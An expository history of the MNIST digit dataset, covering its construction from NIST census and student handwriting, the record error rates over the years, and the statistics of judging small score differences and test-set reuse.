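# The MNIST dataset: how it was made, and what it did and did not measure

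## How Bell Labs researchers built MNIST from government data

MNIST is a collection of 70,000 small grey-scale images of handwritten digits, each labelled with the correct digit. Researchers at AT&T Bell Laboratories assembled it by 1994 from handwriting that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had gathered for the Census Bureau, and the name stands for "Modified NIST". For about two decades, MNIST was a standard test in machine learning, the branch of computing in which programs learn from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer.

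A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, which for digit reading are the ten digits. It learns from one batch of labelled images, the training set, and its makers then score it on a separate batch, the test set. The test images must be separate because a program could get every training image right by storing them all and still be unable to read new handwriting. The usual score is the error rate, the share of test images that the classifier gets wrong. MNIST has 10,000 test images, so each mistake adds 0.01 percentage points to the error rate. A benchmark is a fixed task, dataset and score that many groups use to compare their methods.

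Most of the work of making MNIST was deciding whose handwriting should go into which set. The Bell Labs group took up this question after two earlier collections had disappointed them.

### Friends and envelopes

*Learning Algorithms for Classification*, a 1995 comparison of digit classifiers by LeCun, Jackel and colleagues, described two collections of handwritten digits. For the first, twelve friends of the researchers wrote each digit ten times, one to a box, producing 1,200 images. Six writers usually supplied the training set and the other six the test set. Classifiers at Bell Labs and elsewhere soon passed 99% accuracy, or fewer than six mistakes on 600 test digits, and the group dropped the collection as "too easy".

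To get data closer to real use, the Bell Labs researchers obtained digits from handwritten ZIP codes from the US Postal Service and its consultants at Arthur D. Little. They had 7,064 digits for training and 2,007 for testing. A program had split the ZIP codes into single digits, sometimes badly. For example, a 7 that lost its bar looked like a 1 but was still labeled 7. About 2% of the test digits were badly split, which limited the accuracy any classifier could reach. The researchers removed the worst cases from the training set but left such cases in the test set to stay objective.

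The Postal Service asked Bell Labs not to share these digits. Other researchers received images of whole ZIP codes and separated the digits themselves, often by hand, so no two groups tested on quite the same images. The collection also had less training data than the classifiers needed, and a 3% error rate on the test set meant only 60 mistakes, so few that chance could explain much of the difference between two methods.

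### The 1992 contest

The Census Bureau had been told for almost three decades that machines would soon be able to read handwriting. In the late 1980s, it enlisted NIST to check. NIST collected handwriting samples from thousands of census field workers around the country and, according to *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges* (2025), from 500 high school students in Maryland, whose samples were meant to be a challenging test from a new population.

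In 1992 the two agencies held an open contest, and Wilkinson, Geist and colleagues reported the results in *The First Census Optical Character Recognition System Conference* (1992). Each contestant received a disc with more than 300,000 isolated letters and digits handwritten by census workers. The digits on this disc, from NIST's Special Database 3 (SD-3), are called the "census digits" below. About three weeks later contestants received a second disc, without labels, which included 58,646 digits written by the high school students. These are the "student digits", NIST's Test Data 1 (TD-1). To establish the correct answers, NIST had used its own recognition software for part of the labelling and had a person check every label, as Wilkinson, Garris and Geist describe in *Machine-Assisted Human Classification of Segmented Characters For OCR Testing and Training*.

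Twenty-nine organisations signed up, and 26 returned results for more than 45 systems. About half of the systems misread fewer than 5% of the digits. The best entry, from OCR Systems, Inc. of Pennsylvania, misread 1.56%, about as often as a human reader did on part of the same material. AT&T entered four systems, with error rates of 3.16%, 3.67%, 4.10% and 4.84%. Its 3.16% was the second-lowest error rate in the contest. The contestants ran the test unsupervised on their own premises, and the organisers warned buyers not to choose a product based on these results.

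Many contestants had expected to do much better. According to LeCun and colleagues, these contestants had set aside some of the census digits, trained on the rest, and seen error rates below 1% on the digits they had held back. This was a valid test of how well a classifier would read digits written by other census workers, but NIST scored the classifiers on digits written by teenagers. This is an example of distribution shift, a difference in kind between the data a model is trained on and the data it is later used on.

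### How large the shift was, and where it came from

Most contestants remarked that the student digits seemed different and harder, and one of them suggested a way to check. Patrick Grother of NIST ran the test, training and testing one type of classifier on every pairing of the two sources. Grother took 500 writers from each source and divided each group into ten blocks of 50. For tests within a source, the classifier was trained on nine blocks and tested on the tenth, with each block taking a turn as the test block. For tests across sources, it was trained on 450 writers from one source and tested on all ten blocks of the other. The simple classifier reduced each image to 48 numbers that captured the main ways digit images vary, then labeled new images by a vote of all the training examples, with closer examples counting for more.

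| | Tested on census digits | Tested on student digits |
|---|---|---|
| **Trained on census digits** | 1.7% | 6.8% |
| **Trained on student digits** | 3.5% | 3.8% |

NIST had not tuned the classifier, so the absolute error rates matter less than the pattern. When trained on census digits, the classifier made four times as many errors on students' digits as on those of unfamiliar census workers. When trained on student digits, it had nearly the same error rate on both groups. Grother concluded that the student digits cover the range of shapes in the census digits and include others as well. Grother's follow-up, *Cross-validation comparison of NIST OCR databases* (1993), reported that the student images were 11% more variant and that classifiers from outside NIST had shown the same effect.

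Why the two sources differed is less certain. Wilkinson and colleagues suspected motivation. The census digits came from the 2,100 field workers, out of 3,400, who had bothered to return the form to their employer, while the students filled theirs in as a short exercise during a maths or science class. (The report added that the students' attitude was probably closer to that of the general public facing a census form, which would make the harder digits the more relevant ones for the Census Bureau.)

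Handwriting style also played some part. The European crossed seven, which has a bar through its stem, was far more common among the students. Kodak entered two versions of its digit reader that differed only in whether crossed sevens were added to the census digits used for training. Adding them cut the error rate from 4.7% to 4.1%.

A third possible cause of the difference between the two sets was the software NIST used to cut the forms into single characters. NIST used an older program on the census forms than on the student forms, and the older one often failed where characters touched or overlapped. Out of a possible 65,000 digits on each set of 500 forms, 53,449 census digits and 58,646 student digits remained after the cutting. If the lost digits were mostly the awkward ones, the software had made the census set cleaner before anyone trained on it. Grother allowed that the difference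 between the two sets might not depend on the writers' letter shapes at all.

The results for letters made the cause even less clear. With capitals, training on either source gave the best results on that same source and about equally bad results on the other (19.4% and 19.3%), so the students' capitals differed from the census workers' but were not more varied. If the students had been careless with digits, they ought to have been careless with letters too. Grother wrote that the explanation by writer population "has not been proven", which was much more cautious than the later Bell Labs account that the test digits came from "uncooperative high school students".

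### Shuffling the writers

Besides the disappointing scores, LeCun and his Bell Labs colleagues complained that NIST's split interfered with how they tuned their classifiers. They adjusted a classifier's capacity, roughly its number of free parameters, to the quantity and complexity of the training data, so that it could capture the shapes of the digits without fitting accidents of the particular sample. This works only if the test data are of the same kind as the training data, and under NIST's split they were not. In *The MNIST Database*, the web page from which most people later downloaded the data, LeCun and Cortes argued more generally that a sensible conclusion about learning methods should not depend on which of the available samples are in the training set and which are in the test set.

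Contestants in 1992 had already asked for something similar. Christopher Burges of AT&T, who sat on the organising committee, compiled their comments with Thomas Vogl for the Wilkinson report. Their comments included requests that NIST split the student digits into training and test parts and provide an index of writers. Another request was for two separate tests, one with test data from the same distribution as the training data and one with test data from a different distribution, since real applications come in both kinds.

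LeCun and colleagues accepted that a mismatch between training and test data like NIST's could occur in practice, but they thought it prudent, and usually possible, to tune a classifier on the kind of data it would be used on. That is reasonable when an engineer knows where the system will be installed. It also meant that the new test set, unlike NIST's, would contain unfamiliar writers only from the same two groups as the training set.

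NIST had scrambled the student digits, so the group used the writer identities to sort them back by person. Digits by the first 250 students went into the new training set and digits by the other 250 into the new test set, nearly 30,000 in each. The group then filled each set to 60,000 with census digits, starting at number 0 in NIST's sequence for the training set and at number 35,000 for the test set. The census digits were ordered by writer, so the gap between the two ranges kept their writers separate too, and no writer appears in both sets.

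The group then processed NIST's images, which were black and white and 128 pixels on a side. It scaled each digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels without changing its proportions. Pixels in the smaller image that covered both ink and paper became grey, so MNIST has shades that the originals lack. Finally, the group placed each digit in a field of 28 by 28 pixels, with the digit's centre of mass (the average position of its ink) at the centre of the field. An MNIST image is therefore a grid of 784 brightness values, each between 0 and 255.

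Finally, the researchers cut the test set from 60,000 images to 10,000. In *Cold Case*, a reconstruction of the dataset, Yadav and Bottou (2019) guessed that the full set may have been annoyingly slow to handle on the computers of the time. The other 50,000 images were never distributed, and the originals are lost.

According to LeCun and Cortes, Corinna Cortes first selected the digits and experimented with them, using a version that centred each digit by its bounding box. Yann LeCun made the publicly released version, which centred each digit by its centre of mass. The official page, *The MNIST Database*, is credited to LeCun, Cortes and Burges. Yadav and Bottou thank Larry Jackel, another member of the Bell Labs group, "for instigating the whole MNIST project".

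The dataset was ready by the summer of 1994, when Léon Bottou joined the group's comparison of classifiers, and the first paper to mention it appeared that October. Yadav and Bottou date its public release to 1998.

### What is in the files

By 2019 nobody had a full record of how the images had been processed. Chhavi Yadav and Bottou wrote a version of the procedure based on the published description and old Bell Labs code. They compared its output with the real MNIST training images, examined the worst matches, and corrected the procedure until the two sets nearly agreed. In the final version, 147 of the 60,000 training images were shifted by one pixel, and apart from those shifts no pixel value differed by more than 3 out of 255. The resulting dataset, QMNIST, includes a reconstruction of the 50,000 missing test digits, which made it possible to check old scores on fresh images.

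The published recipe yielded one zero too many and one eight too few. The extra zero was a duplicate that MNIST's makers had noticed and removed. This is a sign of careful work, since NIST's whole collection of handwritten characters has only three duplicates.

A rounding error in the last step leaves the average digit half a pixel off centre. This does no harm when the training and test images share the error, but a classifier trained on correctly centred digits does substantially worse on the standard test set. The order of the training file can also cause problems. Through most of the file, student digits in random order alternate with census digits in their original sequence, so half of any short run of images probably comes from a single census worker. Many training methods take the images in small consecutive batches, so Yadav and Bottou recommended shuffling the file first.

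The make-up of the test set matters most for interpreting MNIST scores. Its first 5,001 images are digits written by teenage students in Maryland, apparently picked at random from those of the 250 students on the test side. The remaining 4,999 are consecutive digits from the census data, written by only 48 people, about a hundred from each. The small number of census writers matters little because their digits are very clean and add little to the total error, so an MNIST score depends mainly on how a classifier handles the student digits.

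On the MNIST web page, LeCun and Cortes reversed the descriptions of the two halves of the test set, calling the first 5,000 images the cleaner ones, from NIST's training data, and the last 5,000 the harder ones. The published descriptions also give the number of student digits as 58,527, which is 119 too few, and the later ones wrongly call the source of those digits SD-1.

It is unclear which test images produced the earliest results. In their 1995 paper, LeCun and colleagues wrote that they had tested on the "first 10,000 test images" of the full 60,000. They described building that set from nearly 30,000 student digits and then completing it with census digits. If the file kept that order, the first 10,000 would all be student digits, a harder test than the half-and-half set later released to the public. But the web page, which describes the mixed set, lists the same error rates as the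 1995 paper for the same methods, including 8.4% for a simple linear classifier and 0.7% for the best neural network. The early tests therefore probably used the mixed set too, either because the full file was in some other order or because the paper used "first" loosely to mean a selection. It is less likely that the group carried old scores over to a new and easier test set.

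## How MNIST became the standard test, and how it shaped research

The Postal Service digits had failed as a common test because each laboratory cut up the ZIP codes into digits for itself. With MNIST, every group had the same images and training and test split. *Gradient-Based Learning Applied to Document Recognition* (LeCun, Bottou and colleagues, 1998) gave the data's web address in a footnote, and anyone could download the files for free.

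MNIST came as four files: training images, training labels, test images and test labels. Compressed, they totalled less than 12 megabytes. On the web page, LeCun and Cortes recommended the data to people who wanted to try learning methods on real material with "minimal efforts on preprocessing and formatting". The digits were already separated, scaled and centred, so users only had to write a short program to read the files, which were not in a standard image format.

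MNIST was also a convenient size. It had more than eight times as many training images as the Postal Service collection, yet LeNet 5, the main neural network in the 1998 paper, took only two to three days to train on a single 200 MHz processor. The web page also had a table of results, so newcomers could see what they had to beat. By October 2010 the table had more than 60 entries, many of them from outside Bell Labs.

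### The 1995 comparison

The earliest scores in that table come from a comparison that LeCun and colleagues published in 1995. The simplest method they tried was a linear classifier, which, for each digit, multiplies every pixel by a weight and adds up the results, then picks the digit with the highest total. A nearest-neighbour classifier needs no training. It compares a new image pixel by pixel with all 60,000 training images and classifies it using the labels of the closest three. The soft-margin classifier, an early support-vector machine, looks for the boundary that leaves the widest gap between one digit and the rest, while allowing some training images to fall on the wrong side.

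LeNet 4 and LeNet 5 are convolutional neural networks, which apply the same small pattern detectors at every position in the image. A detector that has learned to find a stroke in one corner can therefore find it anywhere. Later layers combine the strokes into larger shapes. LeNet 5 had 60,000 adjustable weights to LeNet 4's 17,000, and its training set included distorted copies of the digits. "Boosted" LeNet 4 combined three networks. The second was trained on a set of images half of which the first had misclassified, and the third on images that the first two classified differently.

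The group also tried replacing the last layer of LeNet 4. One version used a nearest-neighbour search on the features the network extracted. The other used "local learning", which trained a new linear classifier for each test image on the training images most like it.

| Method | Error rate | Images rejected to reach 0.5% error | Time per digit | Training time | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
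| Linear classifier | 8.4% | not given | 0.001 s | half a day | 0.016 MB |
| Nearest neighbour | 2.4% | 8.1% | 1 s | none | 12 MB |
| Soft-margin classifier | 1.1% | 1.8% | 2 s | 10 days | 11 MB |
| LeNet 4 | 1.1% | 1.8% | 0.03 s | 14 days | 0.068 MB |
| LeNet 4 with nearest neighbour | 1.1% | 1.6% | 1 s | 14 days | 12 MB |
| LeNet 4 with local learning | 1.1% | 1.4% | 2 s | 14 days | 12 MB |
| LeNet 5 | 0.9% | not given | 0.04 s | 20 days | 0.24 MB |
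| Boosted LeNet 4 | 0.7% | 0.5% | 1.75 times LeNet 4 | 35 days | 0.21 MB |

The times are for a Sparc 10, a workstation of the period. The rejection column shows the share of test images that each classifier had to reject to bring its error rate on the rest down to 0.5%. A machine that reads post or cheques can leave doubtful digits for a person to check, and the Bell Labs group thought that in many applications the rejection rate mattered more than the raw error rate.

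The three versions of LeNet 4 all had an error rate of 1.1%, but they differed in how many images they had to reject. Plain LeNet 4 had to set aside 180 of the 10,000 images, the nearest-neighbour version 160 and the local-learning version 140. However, both modified versions took at least thirty times as long per digit and needed far more memory, so the best choice depended on who was going to use it.

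The soft-margin classifier tied with plain LeNet 4 on both error and rejection, but it was almost seventy times slower and used about 160 times the memory. Its other merit, which the table did not measure, was that its design made no use of the fact that the pixels formed a picture. It would have done just as well if the pixels of every image had been scrambled in the same fixed order, and LeCun and colleagues called its accuracy "most remarkable" for that reason.

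### What the web table left out

In the 1998 paper, LeCun and colleagues still reported rejection rates, memory, training time and the amount of arithmetic per digit. The table on the web page listed only the classifier, the preprocessing, the test error rate and a reference. All three versions of LeNet 4 appeared there with an error rate of 1.1%.

The table also left out larger differences. It listed the same 0.8% error rate for LeNet 5 and for a support-vector machine trained with distorted examples. Based on the figures in the 1998 paper, the support-vector machine needed roughly 28 million multiplications to read one digit, while LeNet 5 needed about 400,000.

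Without the preprocessing column, a reader would have credited the classifier with gains that came from preprocessing. Nearest neighbour had an error rate of 5.0% on the images as supplied, but 2.4% once a program had straightened the slanted digits. Kenneth Wilder of the University of Chicago reduced the error rate of a similar method from 2.83% to 1.22% by straightening and blurring the images, removing specks, and allowing for shifts of up to two pixels. LeCun and Cortes asked people who re-centred the digits to report it in their publications, because re-centring alone lowered the error rate of some methods.

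### From 82 errors to nine

LeNet 5 had an error rate of 0.95% when trained on the 60,000 original images. The 1998 paper compared training sets of 15,000, 30,000 and 60,000 images, and the results suggested that more data would help. The group therefore made 540,000 extra images by randomly shifting, scaling, squeezing and slanting the originals. LeNet 5's error rate fell to 0.8%, or 82 misclassified images, though boosted LeNet 4 still had the lowest rate, at 0.7%.

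Better distortions brought the next big improvement. *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*, by Simard, Steinkraus and Platt (2003), said the most important practice was to have a training set "as large as possible". They added elastic distortions, which bend a digit's strokes much as small uncontrolled hand movements would. Their convolutional network had an error rate of 0.6% with ordinary distortions and 0.4% with elastic ones. The error rate of a plain network without convolution fell from 1.6% to 0.7%, matching the old Bell Labs record.

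Over the following years many entries became more elaborate. Researchers combined neural networks with support-vector machines, or trained networks layer by layer without labels before the main training, which brought the record error rate down to 0.39% in 2006. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) asked whether this complexity was necessary. They trained a plain network, one of the oldest types tested on MNIST, with 12 million weights and newly distorted the training images on every pass. A graphics card made the training about forty times faster. After 114.5 hours the network had an error rate of 0.35%, and the group suggested that progress in hardware might matter more than progress in algorithms. This was hard to dispute because an old method had beaten the complicated ones on the same 10,000 test images.

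Later records came from committees, groups of networks whose answers are averaged or put to a vote. *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Committee of Deep Neural Nets on GPUs* (2011) reported 0.31% error for a committee of plain networks. Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber (2012), in *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification*, reached 0.23% with 35 convolutional networks. They stretched or squeezed the digits to six widths, trained five networks on each width and five on the original images, and averaged the outputs. The individual networks averaged 0.44%. A single network trained on all seven versions reached 0.52%, so the gain came from combining networks rather than from the extra images. Each network took almost 14 hours to train, and the whole committee took about 490 hours.

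*Regularization of Neural Networks using DropConnect* (Wan, Zeiler and colleagues, 2013) lowered the record error rate to 0.21%. DropConnect adapts dropout, which switches off a random half of the units in a layer for each training example to make it harder for the network to memorise the training set. DropConnect switches off random connections instead. The record was set by a committee of five networks trained with DropConnect, but a committee of five networks trained the same way without it also scored 0.21%.

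DropConnect did help when the networks had less other help. On the original images, with no cropping, rotation or scaling, a committee of networks without either technique misread 0.67% of the digits, one with DropConnect 0.57%, and one with dropout 0.52%. Dropout, the older technique, therefore did best in this plainer test, although it came last, at 0.27%, in the test that produced the record of 0.21%, so the record alone is misleading about both techniques.

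*An Ensemble of Simple Convolutional Neural Network Models for MNIST Digit Recognition* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2020) reported an error rate of 0.09%, or nine of the 10,000 test images. It combined nine networks of three kinds by voting, first among networks of the same kind and then among the three kinds. The group selected the networks by their scores on the test set and reported the best combination it found, so it is unclear how much of the latest gain was real. Combinations drawn at random had an average error rate of 0.19%.

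### What carried over to other problems

Several of the ideas in this record also worked on tasks other than recognising isolated digits. LeNet 5 became the core of a commercial system that read millions of bank cheques. In their 2012 paper, Cireşan and colleagues tried committees of convolutional networks on Chinese characters, traffic signs and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. On the photographs, the committee's error rate was 11.21%, compared with a previous best of 18.50%. Distorting the training images helped there too, as random shifts of at most 5% cut a single network's error rate from 28% to 20%.

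Other gains depended on the images being handwriting. Straightening slanted digits and varying their width make little sense for a photograph of a bird. Cireşan and colleagues used elastic distortions only for written characters, and for traffic signs they adjusted contrast instead of width. The same contrast adjustments raised the average error rate of single networks on the CIFAR-10 photographs from 15.9% to 18.9%. In the 2010 experiments, the group rotated ones and sevens less than other digits because the two look so alike.

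General ideas and tricks specific to digits counted equally toward an MNIST score. Heavy computing could also improve a score. LeCun and colleagues had partly defended this in 1998, arguing that training time matters to a system's designer but hardly to its user, who would accept long training for a slightly more accurate product. The argument does not extend to the computation needed to run the system. A committee of 35 networks has to run all 35 for every digit, and the table did not report that computation.

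Judging methods by a single number also has advantages. In *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, a study of how researchers use datasets, Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021) point out that a shared benchmark spares poorer institutions the expense of collecting data. It also lets a field agree quickly on what counts as an improvement, without waiting for peer review or a theoretical explanation. They also report the complaint that needing record scores to get published discourages new ideas that do not yet beat existing methods.

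### How widely the habit spread

Koch and colleagues examined the datasets used in more than 26,000 machine-learning papers, mostly from 2015 to 2020, and grouped the papers by task. For each task they calculated a Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that economists apply to incomes. It is 0 if researchers use all the datasets equally and 1 if they all use the same one. By 2020 the median task had a coefficient of 0.60. After allowing for the size and age of the tasks, they estimated that the coefficient rose by 0.113 over the period. Datasets from twelve institutions accounted for more than half of all uses.

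These figures describe the whole field and not MNIST in particular, but MNIST fits the pattern. It came from a wealthy industrial laboratory, and researchers with no interest in reading digits adopted it as a test of learning methods in general. Such borrowing was common in computer vision. In half of its research communities, at least 71.9% of dataset use involved data made for some other task. (Koch and colleagues also mention MNIST as a dataset that came to seem overused and too easy, which is why other researchers built replacements.)

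### Teaching and small experiments

In 2020, An and colleagues described MNIST as an "entry-level" dataset. It is common in teaching, where students can train a network on it and see the result quickly. François Fleuret's course slides, *Dropout*, use MNIST to show what that technique does. A network with a conventional penalty on large weights misreads 1.62% of the test images, while one with dropout and a cap on the weights misreads 1.05%. Both error rates are far from the record, but the slides only have to show a difference between two otherwise similar networks.

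Researchers use MNIST for experiments that would be slow or expensive on large models. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described "subliminal learning", in which one AI model picks up a trait from another by training on its output, even when the output has no visible connection with the trait. In their small MNIST version, a "teacher" network had ten outputs for the digits and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher was trained to recognize digits using only the first ten, and a "student" network was then trained to imitate the three extra outputs. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) reports that the student identified more than half of the MNIST test digits correctly.

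Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, repeated the experiment 100 times. Teacher and student began with identical random weights, and the student trained only on images of random noise. Its accuracy on digits averaged 55.28% and ranged from 26% to 76% across runs; guessing would give about 10%. On 78% of the training steps, the change that brought the student's three meaningless outputs closer to the teacher's also moved it very slightly towards reading digits. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each step that helped with digits, the student copied the teacher's outputs as well as before, but its accuracy on digits dropped to 10.14%.

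Such interventions are easy in a small network, but an explanation found there may not hold for larger models. In language models, *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* attributes the effect to a steering vector, roughly a constant shift in the model's internal activity. When the researchers let an MNIST student learn only such shifts, its accuracy stayed close to 10%. They left explaining the effect in digit networks to future work.

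*Weight-Space Programming builds neural networks like a 1990s researcher* (Toumbourou, 2026) describes a more unusual experiment from November 2026, in which Anthropic's language model Claude Fable 5.2 had to write code that set all 5,994 weights of a small convolutional network. The rules forbade fitting, regression and searching, so Claude could not train the network. After each of its 50 attempts, Claude received a table of which digits the network had confused, a measure of how far off the network's answers were, and its accuracy on 10,000 training images. Claude never saw the test images or the network's score on them.

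Claude began with detectors for lines at four angles and hand-drawn templates of the digits. In the best run, its first attempt classified about 71% of the digits correctly. It used 22 of the 50 attempts in that run to take measurements, which it then used to rebuild the classifier, so the final weights drew indirectly on the training data. The three runs finished with test accuracies of 91.3%, 88.3% and 91.2%. The best run's error rate of 8.7% was lower than the 12% of the linear classifier that the Bell Labs group trained on all 60,000 images without straightening them.

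## How much a difference between two scores can show

The record MNIST error rate fell from 0.23% in 2012 to 0.21% in 2013, which on 10,000 test images means 21 mistakes instead of 23. A gap that small can mislead. The order might have reversed by chance on another 10,000 digits from the same writers. Researchers had spent years choosing their methods by their scores on these images, which can inflate the scores. Some of the test labels are also wrong, so a correct reading can count as a mistake.

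### Chance in 10,000 images

A test set is a sample, and the error rate on it only estimates the rate on all digits of the same kind. Yadav and Bottou use the standard interval for such an estimate:

v ± z·√(v(1 − v)/n)

Here v is the measured error rate, n is the number of test images, and z depends on the confidence level (about 2 for 95%). For 23 errors in 10,000 images, v is 0.0023 and the square root is about 0.0005, which gives an error rate of 0.23% plus or minus about 0.10 percentage points. That range includes the 0.21% reported in 2013. The true margin is probably wider, because the formula treats the images as independent and only about 300 people wrote the test digits.

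Comparing two classifiers on the same images allows a finer test. Images that both read correctly, or that both misread, give no information about which is better. A paired comparison therefore counts only the images on which exactly one of them errs. If the first classifier alone misreads a images and the second alone misreads b, Yadav and Bottou call the first one worse, with 95% confidence, when

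a − b ≥ 1.7·√(a + b)

By this rule, a lead of four images can be enough, whereas at error rates near 1% the two separate intervals overlap until the lead reaches about 40. Four is enough only if the better classifier makes almost no mistakes that the other avoids. If 10 images are missed only by the worse classifier and 6 only by the better one, the lead is still four, but the rule requires 6.8.

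The drop from 23 errors to 21 fails the test however the two committees' errors overlap. The evidence for a real improvement is strongest if the 2013 committee made no mistake that the 2012 committee had avoided. Even then, a is 2 and b is 0, so the difference is 2, and the rule requires 2.4.

The rule is also only approximate at such small counts. If two classifiers are equally good, each image that only one of them misreads is like a coin toss. A score of three to nothing would pass the rule, even though three tosses all go against a given classifier one time in eight. For four tosses the probability is 0.0625, which is still above the usual 5% threshold, and for five it is 0.031. So even a new method that makes no new mistakes needs a lead of five images, or 0.05 percentage points, to meet that threshold.

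*Comparison and Combination of State-of-the-art Techniques for Handwritten Character Recognition* (Keysers, 2007) compared leading MNIST systems in a similar way. Keysers obtained lists of the images that four systems had misread, drew many new test sets at random from the original 10,000 images, and counted how often one system beat another. The 2003 convolutional network of Simard and colleagues, with 0.42% error, beat a nearest-neighbour method with 0.54% error in 92% of the draws. A hypothetical majority vote among all four systems, with 0.35% error, beat the network in 94%. The vote's lead of seven images was slightly better supported than the network's lead of twelve. The vote used the network's answer to break ties, so the two probably made many of the same mistakes and differed on few images.

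### Choosing methods by their test scores

These calculations assume that nobody used the test images to build the classifiers. MNIST has no third set of images for choosing between versions of a method, and Keysers warned that this leads to "training on the testing data". Researchers try different settings on the test images until the score stops improving, then report the best score. Simard's group avoided this by tuning its network on a held-back part of the training images. The makers of the nearest-neighbour method avoided it by choosing its settings on Postal Service digits and running it on the MNIST test set once.

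An and colleagues used test accuracy to choose the networks in their ensemble, which has the record error rate of 0.09%. They trained each network for 150 passes through the training images and kept the version with the best test accuracy. Their strongest kind of network had an average error rate of 0.31% over the last hundred passes, but the average of each network's best pass was 0.23%, a difference of about eight of the 10,000 test images. They then combined networks of the same kind in threes, kept the ten trios of each kind with the highest test accuracy, and joined one trio from each of the three kinds. This allowed 1,000 combinations, and the best made nine mistakes.

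The new committee's nine mistakes against the 2013 committee's 21 would pass the paired rule even if the two never misread the same image. But the rule is meant for one comparison chosen in advance, not for the best of 1,000. The most favourable case for the new committee is that the older one also made all nine of its mistakes, leaving a count of 12 to 0. Equally good classifiers would produce that count once in 4,096 tries, so it would not be very surprising after 1,000 tries. The combinations share many networks, so they amount to fewer than 1,000 independent tries, but choosing which training pass to save adds more. The random combinations averaged 0.19% error, only two mistakes better than the 2013 record, and even they used networks saved at their best test scores.

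### Fifty thousand fresh digits

Reusing the test set can also distort scores across a whole field, even if each group is careful, because later researchers build on whatever scored well before. In a 2019 master's thesis on reconstructing MNIST, Yadav compared a long series of papers to a single learning system that overfits the test set. Researchers could use the 50,000 restored digits in QMNIST to measure this distortion, because no one had tuned a classifier on them.

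Yadav and Bottou trained classifiers on the original MNIST training images and tested them on three sets: the original 10,000 test images, their own reconstruction of those same images, and the 50,000 restored images. The second set was a control. If the reconstruction had changed the images in a way that mattered, the error rates on the first two sets would have differed, but none in the table below differed by more than 0.01 percentage points.

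| Classifier | Error on the old 10,000 | Error on the restored 50,000 | Relative rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | 2.95% | 3.19% | 8% |
| Plain network, 800 hidden units | 1.61% | 2.02% | 25% |
| Support-vector machine | 1.47% | 1.80% | 22% |
| Single network from an online contest | 0.86% | 0.97% | 13% |
| LeNet-5 | 0.82% | 1.08% | 32% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.41% | 0.51% | 24% |
| VGG-11 | 0.37% | 0.53% | 43% |
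| Ensemble of three networks from the same contest | 0.24% | 0.32% | 33% |

Every classifier did worse on the new test digits than on the old ones, but the ranking barely changed. ResNet-18 and VGG-11 belong to families of convolutional networks that became popular for recognising photographs. VGG-11 beat ResNet-18 by four images on the old test and lost by about ten out of 50,000 on the new one, too few to show which is better.

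LeNet-5 also led the single contest network by four images on the old test, but later lost to it by about 55. A gap of 55 satisfies the paired rule if the two networks misread some of the same images, as they almost certainly did, so the old test probably ranked them in the wrong order. But each network made more than 80 mistakes on the old test, and a four-image lead would have satisfied the rule only if nearly all of those mistakes were on the same images.

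Choosing settings on the old test did little harm. The best number of neighbours for the nearest-neighbour method and the best settings for the support-vector machine were the same on both sets. The plain network did best with 700 hidden units on the old test and 1,100 on the new one, but a paired test on the old images showed no significant difference between networks with 300 to 1,100 units.

### Why rankings outlast scores

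Yadav and Bottou attribute the stable order to pairing. In their example, one classifier makes 200 mistakes and another makes 170. The first alone misclassifies 40 images, and the second alone misclassifies 10. The difference of 30 exceeds the 12 required by the rule for a single comparison.

If researchers make many comparisons on the same test set, some will pass the rule by luck. The Bonferroni correction guards against this by dividing the permitted 5% chance of a false conclusion by the number of comparisons. This raises the required difference, but only slowly, because large accidental differences are rare. In the example, the conclusion would still hold if it were one of up to 4,545 comparisons, or about 4,200 using exact coin-toss probabilities. The correction also widens the interval for a single score. With only 50 experiments, the first classifier's error rate becomes 2% give or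 take 0.5 points, a range that now includes the second classifier's 1.7%.

However, 4,545 is not a safe allowance for a real benchmark, because the correction applies to comparisons fixed before anyone sees a result. Researchers usually design the next experiment after seeing the results of the last one.

### Reuse or harder digits?

The higher error rates on the restored digits do not by themselves prove that reuse had made the old scores too good. All the classifiers were tested on the same 10,000 images, so if those images happened to be slightly easy, every error rate would rise on fresh digits even without reuse. The rises in the table are therefore not independent pieces of evidence. If each rise is considered alone, sampling error would produce one as large as LeNet-5's about one time in a hundred, and one as large as the ensemble's about one time in ten.

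The mix of sources does not explain the rise. The harder student digits make up half of the old test set and, by Yadav and Bottou's counts, about 49% of the restored images, which should have made the new test very slightly easier. The student digits in both parts come from the same 250 students. The census digits are less well matched, since those in the old test set came from only 48 people, who may have written more neatly than the other census workers. Comparing errors on the student digits alone would remove this doubt. This is possible because QMNIST identifies the writer of every digit, but Yadav and Bottou's tables show only totals.

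The results only partly fit the idea that reuse was the main cause, which predicts the largest relative rise in error for the methods that researchers had tuned longest on MNIST. Nearest neighbour, which has very little to tune, did have the smallest relative rise. But VGG-11 had the largest, and its design came from work on photographs, while LeNet-5 was developed alongside MNIST at Bell Labs. Yadav and Bottou concluded that damage from reuse exists but is "far less severe than feared". The claim about severity is the safer one, because even if reuse caused the whole rise, it had hidden at most about 0.4 percentage points of error in these classifiers.

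Similar experiments on photographs found much larger drops. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues collected new test images for CIFAR-10 and found that accuracy fell by 4 to 10 percentage points for a broad range of networks. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), the same group tested more models and added ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They reported drops of 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and 11 to 14 on ImageNet. The best CIFAR-10 model fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, which almost tripled its error rate.

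Again the order of the models hardly changed. Each point of improvement on the old CIFAR-10 test corresponded to about 1.7 points on the new one. This is evidence against reuse as the cause, because later models had been tuned against the old test for longer and should have gained less on new images. Recht and colleagues concluded that their new photographs were slightly harder, even though they had copied the original collection procedures closely. When they kept only the easiest new ImageNet candidates, the models' accuracy was almost exactly the same as on the old test.

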